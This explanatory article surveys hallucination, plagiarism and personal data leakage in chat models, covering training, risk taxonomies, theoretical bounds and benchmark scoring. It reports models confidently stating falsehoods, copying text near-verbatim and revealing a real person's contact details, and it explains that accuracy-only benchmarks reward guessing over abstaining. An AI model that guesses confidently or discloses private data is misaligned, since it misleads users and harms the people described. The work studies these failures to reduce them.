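# Hallucination, plagiarism and personal data leakage in deployed language models

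## What is a chat model doing when it invents, copies or leaks?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. People converse with such models through chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to look up facts, draft documents and ask for advice. The replies are usually fluent and polite, but they can do harm by stating something false, reproducing somebody else's work or revealing private details about a person.

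The following examples are hypothetical. A paralegal asks a chat model for a precedent on late grain deliveries, and the reply cites a case that doesn't exist, *Harlow v. Penbrook Grain* (1987), with a court and a page number. A student asks for a short introduction to the decline of river eels, and the reply includes a paragraph copied word for word from a magazine article, without the journalist's name. Someone types a woman's full name and asks how to reach her, and the reply gives her real mobile number.

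In all three cases, the program continued the text in front of it in a way that was plausible for text of that kind. The continuation about the lawsuit matched no source, the one about eels closely matched a source, and the one with the phone number matched a private record.

### How the text comes about

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It contains billions of numbers called weights, which determine how an input turns into an output. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an example from *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), a model trained on fairy tales is likely to give "time" the highest probability after "once upon a". A separate procedure, called sampling, then picks one token. The simplest version always picks the most probable token, but most others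 choose partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete, and no step checks whether the statements in the reply are true.

The weights get their values in training. The program reads a huge body of text and adjusts the weights to make each actual next token more probable. *PretrainRL* (2026) gives the standard objective, which for a single text x comes to

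$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}; \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x_i for the token at position i, and x_{<i} for everything before it. Training makes L as small as possible on average over all the texts. A real next token adds about 0.7 to the total if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true, who wrote it, or whether the next token is a digit in someone's phone number.

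Most of the training text comes from the web. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares four recipes for training data, and web pages make up between 76.9% and 100% of each. The lowest share is in the recipe for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published every stage of the models' training. The main training run used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

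They also describe finding personal data in one of the more respectable parts of the collection, a crawl of PDF files that started from academic sites and did not bypass paywalls. Before training, the team removed files that contained personal data if they were a type of document that its authors didn't mean for the public. For example, the team removed bank statements but could keep a conference paper that names its authors' employers. The filter removed 4.9% of the files at that stage, or more than 7 million.

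This training produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may well respond with more questions, since questions on the web often come in lists. Further training turns it into a chat model. The Olmo 3 team trained first on example conversations, then on pairs of a better and a worse reply, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and receives a reward for the good ones. For a 32-billion-parameter version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, base training took about 47 days and the further training about 9. The chat model is the same network with adjusted weights, so it can still contain text that the base model memorised.

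A deployed chat model's context is everything it receives as input for a reply, including the user's question, the operator's instructions, uploaded files and earlier messages. Many products also use retrieval, in which software fetches documents when the user asks a question and adds them to the context. The model then continues from those documents as it would from any other text.

### Why one process gives three failures

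What the model writes depends largely on how probability is spread across the possible next tokens. If a single token has nearly all the probability at every step, the model reproduces one particular sequence. When the probability is spread over many tokens, sampling picks one of them and the sentence continues just as fluently.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it guessed 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. By contrast, in the older *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) gave a short snippet of internet text to GPT-2, a base model from 2019, and it completed the text with a real man's work address, email, phone and fax, which appeared on only six web pages.

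Birthdays and phone numbers follow no pattern from which anyone could work them out. If a model gets one right, barring a lucky guess, the answer came from its training data or its context. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) argues more generally that a confident claim about an unseen case may be a valid inference or a hallucination, and that for rare facts with little reusable structure, accuracy can require memorisation. So memorisation is not a defect in itself, though the capacity that lets a model give the date of an obscure treaty also lets it give out a stranger's phone number.

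A chat model copies when the sequence it remembers is long. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and its complaint showed the chat model GPT-4 continuing *Times* articles for hundreds of words with only a few scattered changes. Text that matches a source over long runs of words, with small differences, is called near-verbatim.

OpenAI answered that the newspaper had manipulated the model into copying its articles. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the lawsuit by suggesting that one could also find the day's front page on a toothpick, given exact enough instructions for measuring it. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a model is not neutral in this way, because training has made it far better at producing some texts than others. They seem to be right, because the instructions for measuring the toothpick would have to contain the whole article, whereas GPT-4 supplied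 hundreds of words that were not in the prompt.

A model can avoid one of these failures by committing another. Kalai and colleagues describe two imaginary models that never state a falsehood. One answers everything with "I don't know". The other returns a random text from an error-free training set, so it would never hallucinate but would do nothing except copy. They also warn against blaming errors on word-by-word generation, since people also speak one word at a time. They argue that errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language, whatever order it produces the words in.

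### The terms

A **hallucination** is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source the model received. The citation to *Harlow v. Penbrook Grain* is false. If a summary mentions a penalty clause that isn't in the contract, that mention is unsupported, even if the parties agreed on a penalty elsewhere.

Researchers disagree about what "hallucination" means. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They want to reserve the term for confident errors, and the phrase "presents as fact" mostly captures this restriction. An answer such as "I am not sure, but perhaps 1987" is not a hallucination, because it warns the reader that it may be wrong. A model that declines to answer because it lacks the information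 is abstaining, which is not hallucination either.

**Plagiarism** is output that reuses someone's wording, structure or idea without crediting them. Lee, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Do Language Models Plagiarize?*, distinguish verbatim copying, paraphrase and the reuse of a core idea, and found all three in text from GPT-2. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, adopt a definition on which the plagiarist implies that the work is their own. This arguably excludes programs, which don't imply authorship. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) avoids the problem by using the term "automated plagiarism" for misattribution that comes from the generation process and needs no intent. The difference between a person and a program still matters for blame, because the student who hands in the eel paragraph has plagiarised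 a journalist but could not have known this from the reply.

**Personal data leakage** is output that discloses true information about an identifiable person, such as the woman's mobile number, to someone not entitled to it.

Leaking personal data can do harm even when the data was already public, though leaks are often defended on the ground that anything in the training data was public anyway. Lee and colleagues point out that those who collect web text do not consider how information first got there; a hacker may have stolen it and posted it. Wallace and colleagues add that even people who publish their own contact details do so for some purpose, and a customer service chatbot does not serve that purpose by giving the details out. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, compare the effect of such leaks to doxing, the malicious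 publication of someone's private details.

**Memorisation** is the encoding of specific training text in a model's weights, so that someone can recover it from the model. It happens during training, and the text is there even if no one ever prompts the model to output it. **Extraction** is getting the model to output that text.

In *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) found no universally accepted definition of how closely recovered text must match the original to count as memorized. They use a hypothetical example to show why exact matching is too narrow for privacy. John Smith's phone number appears in one training sentence. If the model later outputs a quite different sentence that still links Smith to his number, a search for copied sentences will miss the leak.

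The definitions of toxicity that Weidinger and colleagues collect include insults, threats, demeaning language and incitement to violence. A toxicity filter lets through the invented lawsuit, the journalist's paragraph and the mobile number because none of them contains an offensive word.

### Three pairs that people confuse

**Plagiarism and copyright infringement.** Copyright is a legal right over a work, while plagiarism breaks a norm about credit. *LLMs and Memorization* (2024), which works from European law, notes that copyright protects the expression of ideas and never the ideas themselves, and that reproducing protected text takes the author's consent or a statutory exception. The two can therefore come apart in both directions:

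- A reply that reproduces a whole chapter of a new novel, with the author's name on top, is not plagiarism but may well infringe copyright.
- A reply that restates a scholar's argument in fresh words, without the scholar's name, is plagiarism and probably infringes nothing.
- A reply that passes off a paragraph by an author who died two centuries ago is plagiarism of a text that copyright no longer covers.

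A developer could detect word-for-word matches and have the system rephrase them. Wührl and colleagues point out that the rephrased text would still be plagiarism under the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computer science. Those rules explicitly list automated rephrasing without attribution as an offence.

**A false statement about a person and a leaked true one.** If the reply had given the wrong mobile number for the woman, it would have been a hallucination. Her privacy would be intact, though a stranger may get calls meant for her. Giving her real number is a leak. A fact-checker would flag the wrong number and pass the right one, so checking accuracy does not prevent leaks.

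A model's output can mix real personal data with invention. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-2 generated a news story about a real murder that named the actual victim but falsely identified the killer as a real man who had himself been the victim of an unrelated murder. They note that such a misrepresentation raises questions under defamation law, while the mere presence of personal data in the model raises questions under data protection law.

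**Data in the weights and data in the context.** The woman's number could have come from the model's weights or from its context. If it is in the weights, every copy of the model contains it and any user might bring it out. The developer can block it at the output or retrain the model. If it is in the context, the model may never have memorised it. For example, a fault in retrieval might cause a travel company's assistant to pull up another customer's booking. The leak lasts only while the assistant can retrieve the booking, so correcting the access rights ends it. Examining the training data would not reveal this fault.

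A model can also answer wrongly when the right material is in its context. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials the model answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the question and has only one D.

When a chat model plagiarizes, whether it could have credited the source depends on how it got the text. A system that has just fetched an article can name it, because it has the article and its address. Text generated from the model's weights usually comes with no such record, and most of the methods that Wührl and colleagues survey for tracing output to training data try to reconstruct the link afterwards.

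## How are these harms classified?

Researchers, governments and industry groups have published many lists of what can go wrong with AI systems. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 74 of these lists, which contain 1,725 risks in total. They sorted the risks into 24 types and found that the average list covers only 8 of them.

Five of the better-known lists of harms have a category for leaked personal data, and four of the five have one for false statements, but a category for copying is harder to find.

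### Harm from true and from false information

Weidinger and colleagues sorted 21 risks of language models into six areas: discrimination and toxicity, information hazards, misinformation harms, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and a sixth that covers automation, unequal access and environmental damage.

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information, such as the woman's real mobile number. Misinformation harms come from false or misleading information, such as the invented lawsuit. A reply that leaves out something vital can also count, even if it isn't strictly false, because it can give the user a harmful belief. A model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it.

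Copying has no area of its own. The discussion of leaked private data briefly mentions copyrighted text as another kind of sensitive text that models memorise. The last area includes the risk that automation undermines parts of the creative economy, but that harm is economic and can occur whether or not the source is credited. None of the 21 risks covers what the journalist in the eel example would complain about.

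### Four later lists

The AI Risk Repository, by Slattery and colleagues in an MIT-led group, classifies each risk by its cause and by the kind of harm. The first scheme records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether they did so on purpose, and whether it was before or after deployment. The second puts leaked and correctly inferred private information in one category and false or misleading information in another.

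Plagiarism is listed as an example under fraud and scams, where someone uses AI to cheat in research or education. Reproducing creative work falls under the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. The student with the eel paragraph fits neither category well, because he didn't mean to cheat and one uncredited paragraph has little effect on an industry. The group has not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

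The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and has released a draft successor for comment (NIST, 2026). The framework's supplement on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), defines twelve risks, three of which closely match the harms here: confabulation, data privacy and intellectual property. The definition of the intellectual property risk includes plagiarism, but the fuller description discusses copyright and the imitation of people's likeness or voice, not plagiarism.

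**MLCommons**, an industry association, runs a safety benchmark. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The benchmark sends a chat system 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazards, and uses a group of other models to check whether each reply breaks the rules. The hazards include privacy, intellectual property and defamation. A later MLCommons benchmark adds adversarial prompts and keeps the same hazards.

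There is no category for false statements in general, but a statement counts as defamation if it is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. Under the guidelines, graders check legal, medical, financial and electoral advice for a disclaimer and do not judge its accuracy. A reply that cited *Harlow v. Penbrook Grain* and recommended checking with a lawyer would therefore pass, while correct advice without a disclaimer would fail. The prompts also imitate malicious or vulnerable users asking for something hazardous, so they do not cover a paralegal looking for a precedent.

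The privacy rule is narrower than the definition of leakage used here. It allows publicly available information about a person and forbids sensitive, non-public information that could endanger someone's physical, digital or financial security. GPT-2's completion containing a real man's contact details might be allowed, since the details were on six web pages.

**OWASP.** The Open Worldwide Application Security Project is a non-profit foundation that ranks security risks for software developers. OWASP (2026) released its newest list for language model applications in August. Sensitive information disclosure is second and misinformation seventh, as SC Media reports, and none of the ten categories is about copying. The previous edition's entry on disclosure, *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, mentions intellectual property breaches, but alongside proprietary algorithms and confidential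 business data, so the property at risk seems to be mainly that of the company running the system.

### Who is hurt, and what would prove it

The table classifies each harm by its victims and the evidence that would show it occurred. A data subject is the person a piece of personal data describes.

| Harm | What goes wrong | Who is hurt | Is an attacker needed? | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
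| Hallucination | The reply presents as fact something false, or something that its source does not support | The user who relies on it; third parties whom it describes or whom the user's decision affects | No | A reliable record that contradicts the claim, or the source document, which lacks it |
| Plagiarism | The reply reuses wording, structure or an idea without credit | The author; also a user who passes the text on unawares | No, though a user may want to cheat | The earlier work beside the reply, a match too close for chance or common knowledge, and no credit |
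| Personal data leakage | The reply gives true information about an identifiable person to someone not entitled to it | The data subject; sometimes third parties, such as people who share the address | No, though an attacker may get more out | Confirmation that the information is true and about that person, and that the recipient had no right to it |

The proof of a leak given in the table doesn't show where the data came from. To show that the model had memorised the data, an investigator would also need to find it in the training set and rule out the context as the source.

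Weidinger and colleagues note that memorised text can also leak by chance when someone samples from a model, without any malicious prompting. This matters because some classifications start from the attacker. Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST draft, sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This is useful for defending a system against data theft, but it has no obvious place for the paralegal's invented lawsuit, which involved no attack.

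Security specialists may also underrate harms of this kind. OWASP based three-quarters of its 2026 ranking on a vote among practitioners and the rest on a count of incidents from public vulnerability databases. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the list by the security company Invicti, 6,639 incidents had enough detail to classify. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list. Invicti attributes this to many teams still thinking of misinformation as a user reading a wrong answer, although a model's output may now trigger actions in other software.

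### Why the lists disagree

Weidinger and colleagues trace each risk to its origin because the origin suggests a remedy. They therefore separate leaking private information from inferring it, though the person affected may see both as the same violation. Cleaning the training data can help prevent leaks of memorised text. But a model may infer private information without any private data about the person, and preventing this means restricting what it infers.

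MLCommons needed rules that graders could apply to thousands of replies, one at a time. A grader can easily see whether a reply contains a disclaimer, but checking a dosage or a legal precedent takes research. This is probably why accuracy has such a small part in the rules, though the defamation rule still requires graders to establish that a statement is false.

The three harms group differently depending on what the classifier looks at:

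- By cause, the eel paragraph and the mobile number belong together if both came from memorised text, and the invented lawsuit stands apart. NIST follows this logic when it explains memorisation under data privacy and then refers back to it under intellectual property.
- By victim, a man whom a model falsely accuses belongs with the woman whose number it gives out. Both suffer from a conversation in which they took no part.
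- By legal duty, the categories become copyright, defamation and data protection. Plagiarism drops out unless it also infringes someone's rights, and so do most false statements.

NIST states that it labels each risk by its outcome, its object or its source. For example, "confabulation" is a kind of output, while "intellectual property" is the thing at risk. A footnote in NIST's supplement also groups the twelve risks under malfunction, misuse and harm to society. It lists confabulation under malfunction, intellectual property under harm to society, and data privacy under all three.

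Developers may wrongly assume that a good result on one list covers all three harms. The MLCommons benchmark tests for privacy violations but not for ordinary factual errors. A team that works through OWASP's list will deal with disclosure and misinformation but may never check for uncredited text.

### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. Critics object that a language model perceives nothing, so its errors cannot be failures of perception. NIST prefers "confabulation" and notes some commenters' complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to a machine, which NIST counts as a risk in itself. "Confabulation" fits the lack of intent to deceive somewhat better, but it is open to the same complaint because it comes from the description of human patients who fill gaps in their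 memory with false recollections and believe them.

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed a blunter term in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They drew on Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. The argument fits base models fairly well, since their training objective doesn't measure truth. It is weaker for chat models whose developers also reward correct answers in later training. By Frankfurt's definition, a true statement can also be bullshit, so the word describes how a speaker produces statements and can't be used to count the false ones.

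What each author includes under a term matters more than the term itself. NIST's "confabulation" covers both false content that a system presents confidently and output that contradicts something the system wrote earlier in the same context. A tester can detect such a contradiction without knowing which statement is true.

OWASP's "misinformation" category is even wider, since it includes incomplete and misleading information. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists several causes of it, including hallucination, ambiguous prompts and biased data. Two testers could examine the same replies and report different error rates because only one of them counted contradictions or omissions.

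### Hard cases

Suppose a chat model generates a false claim that a real accountant, whom it names, went to prison for embezzlement. This is a hallucination, not a leak of personal data, but it still harms the accountant, and people have already sued developers over such statements.

If a model's reply falsely accuses an accountant of wrongdoing, the MLCommons rules would treat it as defamation if he is alive. Weidinger and colleagues' scheme would classify it as misinformation, along with their example of a chatbot that gets British and Indian traffic rules wrong. Grouping these errors together obscures who is harmed, since the traffic error mainly endangers people on the road, while the accusation damages someone who may never learn of it. If the reply also gave the accountant's real home address, it would leak personal data too, and correcting the accusation would not remove the address.

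**A real quotation credited to the wrong author** is a hallucination because the attribution is false, and it is also plagiarism under the definition used here because the real author gets no credit. Both labels are useful. A fact-checker who only confirms that the quotation exists will miss the false attribution, and a program that only looks for a name beside copied text will miss the plagiarism.

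NIST's description of confabulation covers false citations, and its intellectual property category covers plagiarism. A reply containing both might not break the MLCommons rules unless it infringed someone's rights or included a quotation damaging enough to defame its supposed author.

A manager pastes a colleague's messages into a chat model and asks why she has been missing deadlines. The model correctly infers that she has multiple sclerosis and tells the manager, although she had told nobody at work about it.

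This is personal data leakage, even though the training data may have contained nothing about her. A search for memorised text would find nothing, and removing personal data before training would not have helped.

In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues classed inferences of sensitive personal details as an anticipated risk and leaks from training data as an observed one. The AI Risk Repository puts both in one category, and NIST's supplement covers both under data privacy. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* that NIST has since updated its separate privacy framework. The MLCommons rule fits these inferences poorly, because an inferred diagnosis does not clearly threaten anyone's physical, digital or financial security.

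If the model had guessed wrongly and stated the guess as fact, the reply would have been a hallucination. It could still have harmed the colleague, and NIST notes that inaccurate inferences can harm people too. The manager can't tell from the reply whether it is a hallucination, and a tester could find out only by learning the colleague's diagnosis.

The classification changes again if the colleague pastes in her own messages and asks about herself. She is entitled to the answer, so the reply is not a leak. Weidinger and colleagues still count such a disclosure as a possible information hazard, because the model may not offer the support and advice on next steps that a doctor can give with a serious diagnosis.

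## Why do models state falsehoods, and how is the rate measured?

Some facts that a model can only memorise, such as the birthdays of little-known people, appear just once in its training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that these one-off facts set a minimum rate at which a model invents things, provided its probabilities match its training text.

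### Facts seen only once

The proof uses an estimate that originated with Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays ten times. One person's birthday comes up four times, another's three times, and three other people's once each. Three of the ten mentions are of birthdays that come up only once, so the next mention has an estimated 30% chance of being a birthday that the collection doesn't yet contain. The estimate is rough with only ten mentions, but it is close when there are millions.

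A model that predicts such text well has to assign about 30% of its probability to birthdays that aren't in its training data. Nothing in that data shows which of these dates are true, and each person has one true date and 364 false ones. Nearly all of this probability therefore goes to false statements, so about 30% of the statements sampled from the model are false.

In its simplest form, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

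$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here n is the number of facts in the training data, counting repeats, and $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of them that appear exactly once. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. For a perfectly calibrated model with a million training facts, of which 20% appear once, and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the floor is 0.2 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19.3%.

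The result depends on several assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary, so nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement likelier than another.
- Falsehoods of the same kind far outnumber facts.
- The training data contain no errors and at most one fact per document, and the documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change.
- The model is calibrated, or nearly so.

Assuming clean data favors the model, since errors in the data would only add to its own. Assuming that the facts are arbitrary is more restrictive, because if most people ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn the habit and would have less to invent. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a version of the bound that drops part of this second assumption becomes uninformative once the training set is large relative to the number of possible unseen statements.

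Calibration is a reasonable assumption for base models. Kalai and colleagues show that if a model gave too little probability to the statements it rates as likely, multiplying those probabilities by a constant would lower the training loss. Training therefore tends to remove this error. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after.

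The same 2025 paper extends the argument to models that receive a question and may answer "I don't know". It starts from a yes-or-no task. Half of the statements in a test set are true and half are random falsehoods, and the model's probability for each statement, compared with a cut-off, counts as its verdict. The error rate of what the model generates then satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

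where err_iiv is the error rate on the yes-or-no task ("is it valid?"), V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of false ones, and δ is a weak measure of miscalibration. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones gets nearly half of the verdicts wrong, so nearly all of the birthdays it generates are wrong too.

For arbitrary facts with N training examples, the paper derives a floor of

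$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where sr is the share of examples whose question appears only once, leaving out examples that answer "I don't know", and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. With 100 million examples, 20% one-offs, 364 wrong dates per person and no miscalibration, the floor is about 18%. The earlier bound gives nothing for birthdays at the 99% level, because its third term alone would be 300/364, or 0.82.

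The yes-or-no argument also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. A model that predicts each word from only the previous two can't determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If the same sentence starting with "He" is equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports experiments in which the size of the effects of one-off facts and miscalibration varied widely with the model and the data. Miao and Kearns therefore use the bound as a guide to the direction of these effects. Because their size varies, a developer can't calculate a model's hallucination rate from its training set.

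The theory also does not explain every invention. Kalai and Vempala note that books and articles are usually mentioned many times, so there is no statistical reason for a calibrated model to invent their titles. The same is presumably true of well-known court cases, which later judgments cite repeatedly. *Harlow v. Penbrook Grain* needs another explanation, and they suggest limited capacity as one possibility.

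### Facts that don't fit

Two papers from 2026 develop this idea. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) analyzes a model with a fixed number of bits for storing a set of random facts. The model then receives plausible statements and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. Every statement outside the set counts as false, so the model never has to guess about facts it hasn't seen, and with enough memory it would make no errors.

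Guo and Li prove that when a model has too little memory, the best strategy under the usual training loss is to give high confidence to every fact, no confidence to most falsehoods, and the same high confidence to the remaining falsehoods. So the model will be sure of some things that are false, even after perfect training on perfect data.

This happens because rejecting more falsehoods takes more memory. In the simplest case, the model accepts every fact and a share ε of the falsehoods, which takes log₂(1/ε) bits per fact when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. Accepting 1% of the falsehoods takes about 6.6 bits per fact, and each further halving of that share takes one more bit. Each person has 364 false birthdays, so a model that accepts 1% of them still accepts three or four per person. Guo and Li saw the predicted pattern in small models they trained on random strings and in larger ones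 they fine-tuned on book identification numbers.

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, separate the facts that a model never saw from those it saw but stored badly. Suppose every question has K equally likely answers. The training data cover a share s of all possible questions, and the model has r bits of memory for each question covered. Its error rate is then at least

$$s\,\delta^{*}(r) + (1-s)\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

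The second term covers unseen questions, where a guess is right one time in K. In the first term, δ*(r) is the lowest possible error rate when each stored fact gets r bits. A fact with ten possible answers takes 3.32 bits to store perfectly, so 160 bits hold about 48 such facts. A model that has to fit 100 of them into the same 160 bits will get at least 27% wrong, even though it saw every one in training.

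The formula assumes that the model answers every question and that the facts share no structure. Wang and colleagues say it describes one mechanism among several. They also taught random facts to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, through a trainable add-on whose size they could vary. For an add-on of a given size, errors on the taught facts rose as they added more.

Compression may be a better explanation for the invented lawsuit. A model could retain what a citation looks like without retaining which citations exist.

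Some errors, however, involve facts that the model can state correctly when asked. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed, presumably because short distances usually go with walking in their training text. In a larger test, the researchers wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Error rates in one version ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model configurations. Models still made many errors in cases where they correctly answered a separate question about the deciding fact.

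### Falsehoods that a model learns from itself

Many chat models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In reinforcement learning, the reward often depends only on the final answer, so training on a correct answer makes the whole chain more likely, including any false statements in it. For example, a chain that correctly ends with "Mount Everest" might earlier have put the mountain in Arizona.

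Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models retain such statements after training. They trained six open models on two sets of 3,609 questions, one about stories and one about general knowledge. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, picked out false statements from reasoning chains that had led to correct answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the falsehood as an option. The researchers compared how often the models chose the falsehood before and after the training step that rewarded it.

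The share rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for falsehoods from questions that the models never trained on. The models retained falsehoods that were later retracted in the same chain almost exactly as well as the others. When "none of the above" was the correct option, the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the rewarded step. A common safeguard, which penalises a model for drifting too far from its starting point, reduced the main effect by only about half a point.

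An increase of five points is modest, and Atmakuru and Goyal caution that picking a falsehood from a list isn't the same as stating it unprompted. But they also found that the falsehoods became more probable as free text after the original question. A model also has many falsehoods to pick up from the chains, since between about a quarter and just over half of their sentences contained a false statement.

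### Why guessing pays

Developers choose models and training methods partly by benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but its scale can still rank "I don't know" below a decent answer that contains a hallucination.

Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold t in the question and to subtract t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score of an answer is

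$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3, as does the later journal article.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. Under ordinary accuracy scoring the same guess is worth 0.6, and even a guess with a 1% chance beats saying "I don't know".

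*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how judging models by accuracy alone discourages improvements. The researchers had four leading models of 2025 answer every question twice, compare the two answers and abstain if they disagreed. This reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who watched only accuracy would reject the method. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every error penalty tested. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to abstain on everything.

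Stating the rule helps only if models act on it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested this on 12 versions of small open models, taken from different stages of training. At t = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the option to abstain and almost ignoring the penalty for errors. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, so the problem may be less severe in larger models.

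Larger models also seem to have a usable signal of their own uncertainty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o's confidence predicted its abstentions about ten times as strongly as other factors, such as question difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train models to adjust to any confidence threshold the user states. An earlier attempt by another group had failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds.

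### Short questions without sources

The simplest test of hallucination works like a quiz:

1. The test's authors collect questions that have one short, undisputed answer. SimpleQA, a widely used set from OpenAI, has 4,326 of them.
2. The model answers without access to the web or to any document.
3. A grader, usually another language model, compares the reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.
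4. The tester reports the share of each.

SimpleQA Verified is a 2025 revision of the SimpleQA question set. PopQA records how popular each subject is, so testers can check whether models make more errors on obscure ones.

Which of two models looks better can depend on whether they are compared by their share of correct answers, wrong answers or abstentions. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 35 wrong and abstains on 5, while model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 35. Model A then has the higher accuracy but also the higher error rate.

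| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 35% | 10% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions attempted | 36.8% | 15.4% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 87.5% | 22.2% |
| Points if an error costs 1 | 25 | 45 |
| Points if an error costs 3 | −45 | 25 |
| Points if an error costs 9 | −255 | −35 |

A is more accurate but does worse on every other measure. B scores higher overall when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than a fifth of a point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 17%. That threshold is low for almost any use in which somebody will act on the answer. With a penalty of 9 points, even B would have scored better by abstaining on every question.

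Kalai and colleagues give a real example from the SimpleQA benchmark. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

Any of the percentages in the second, third and fourth rows could appear in a press release as "the hallucination rate", so a reader needs to know what the errors were divided by. The fourth row measures what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer. It can mislead on its own because a model with 99 right answers and one wrong one would score 100%, the worst possible result.

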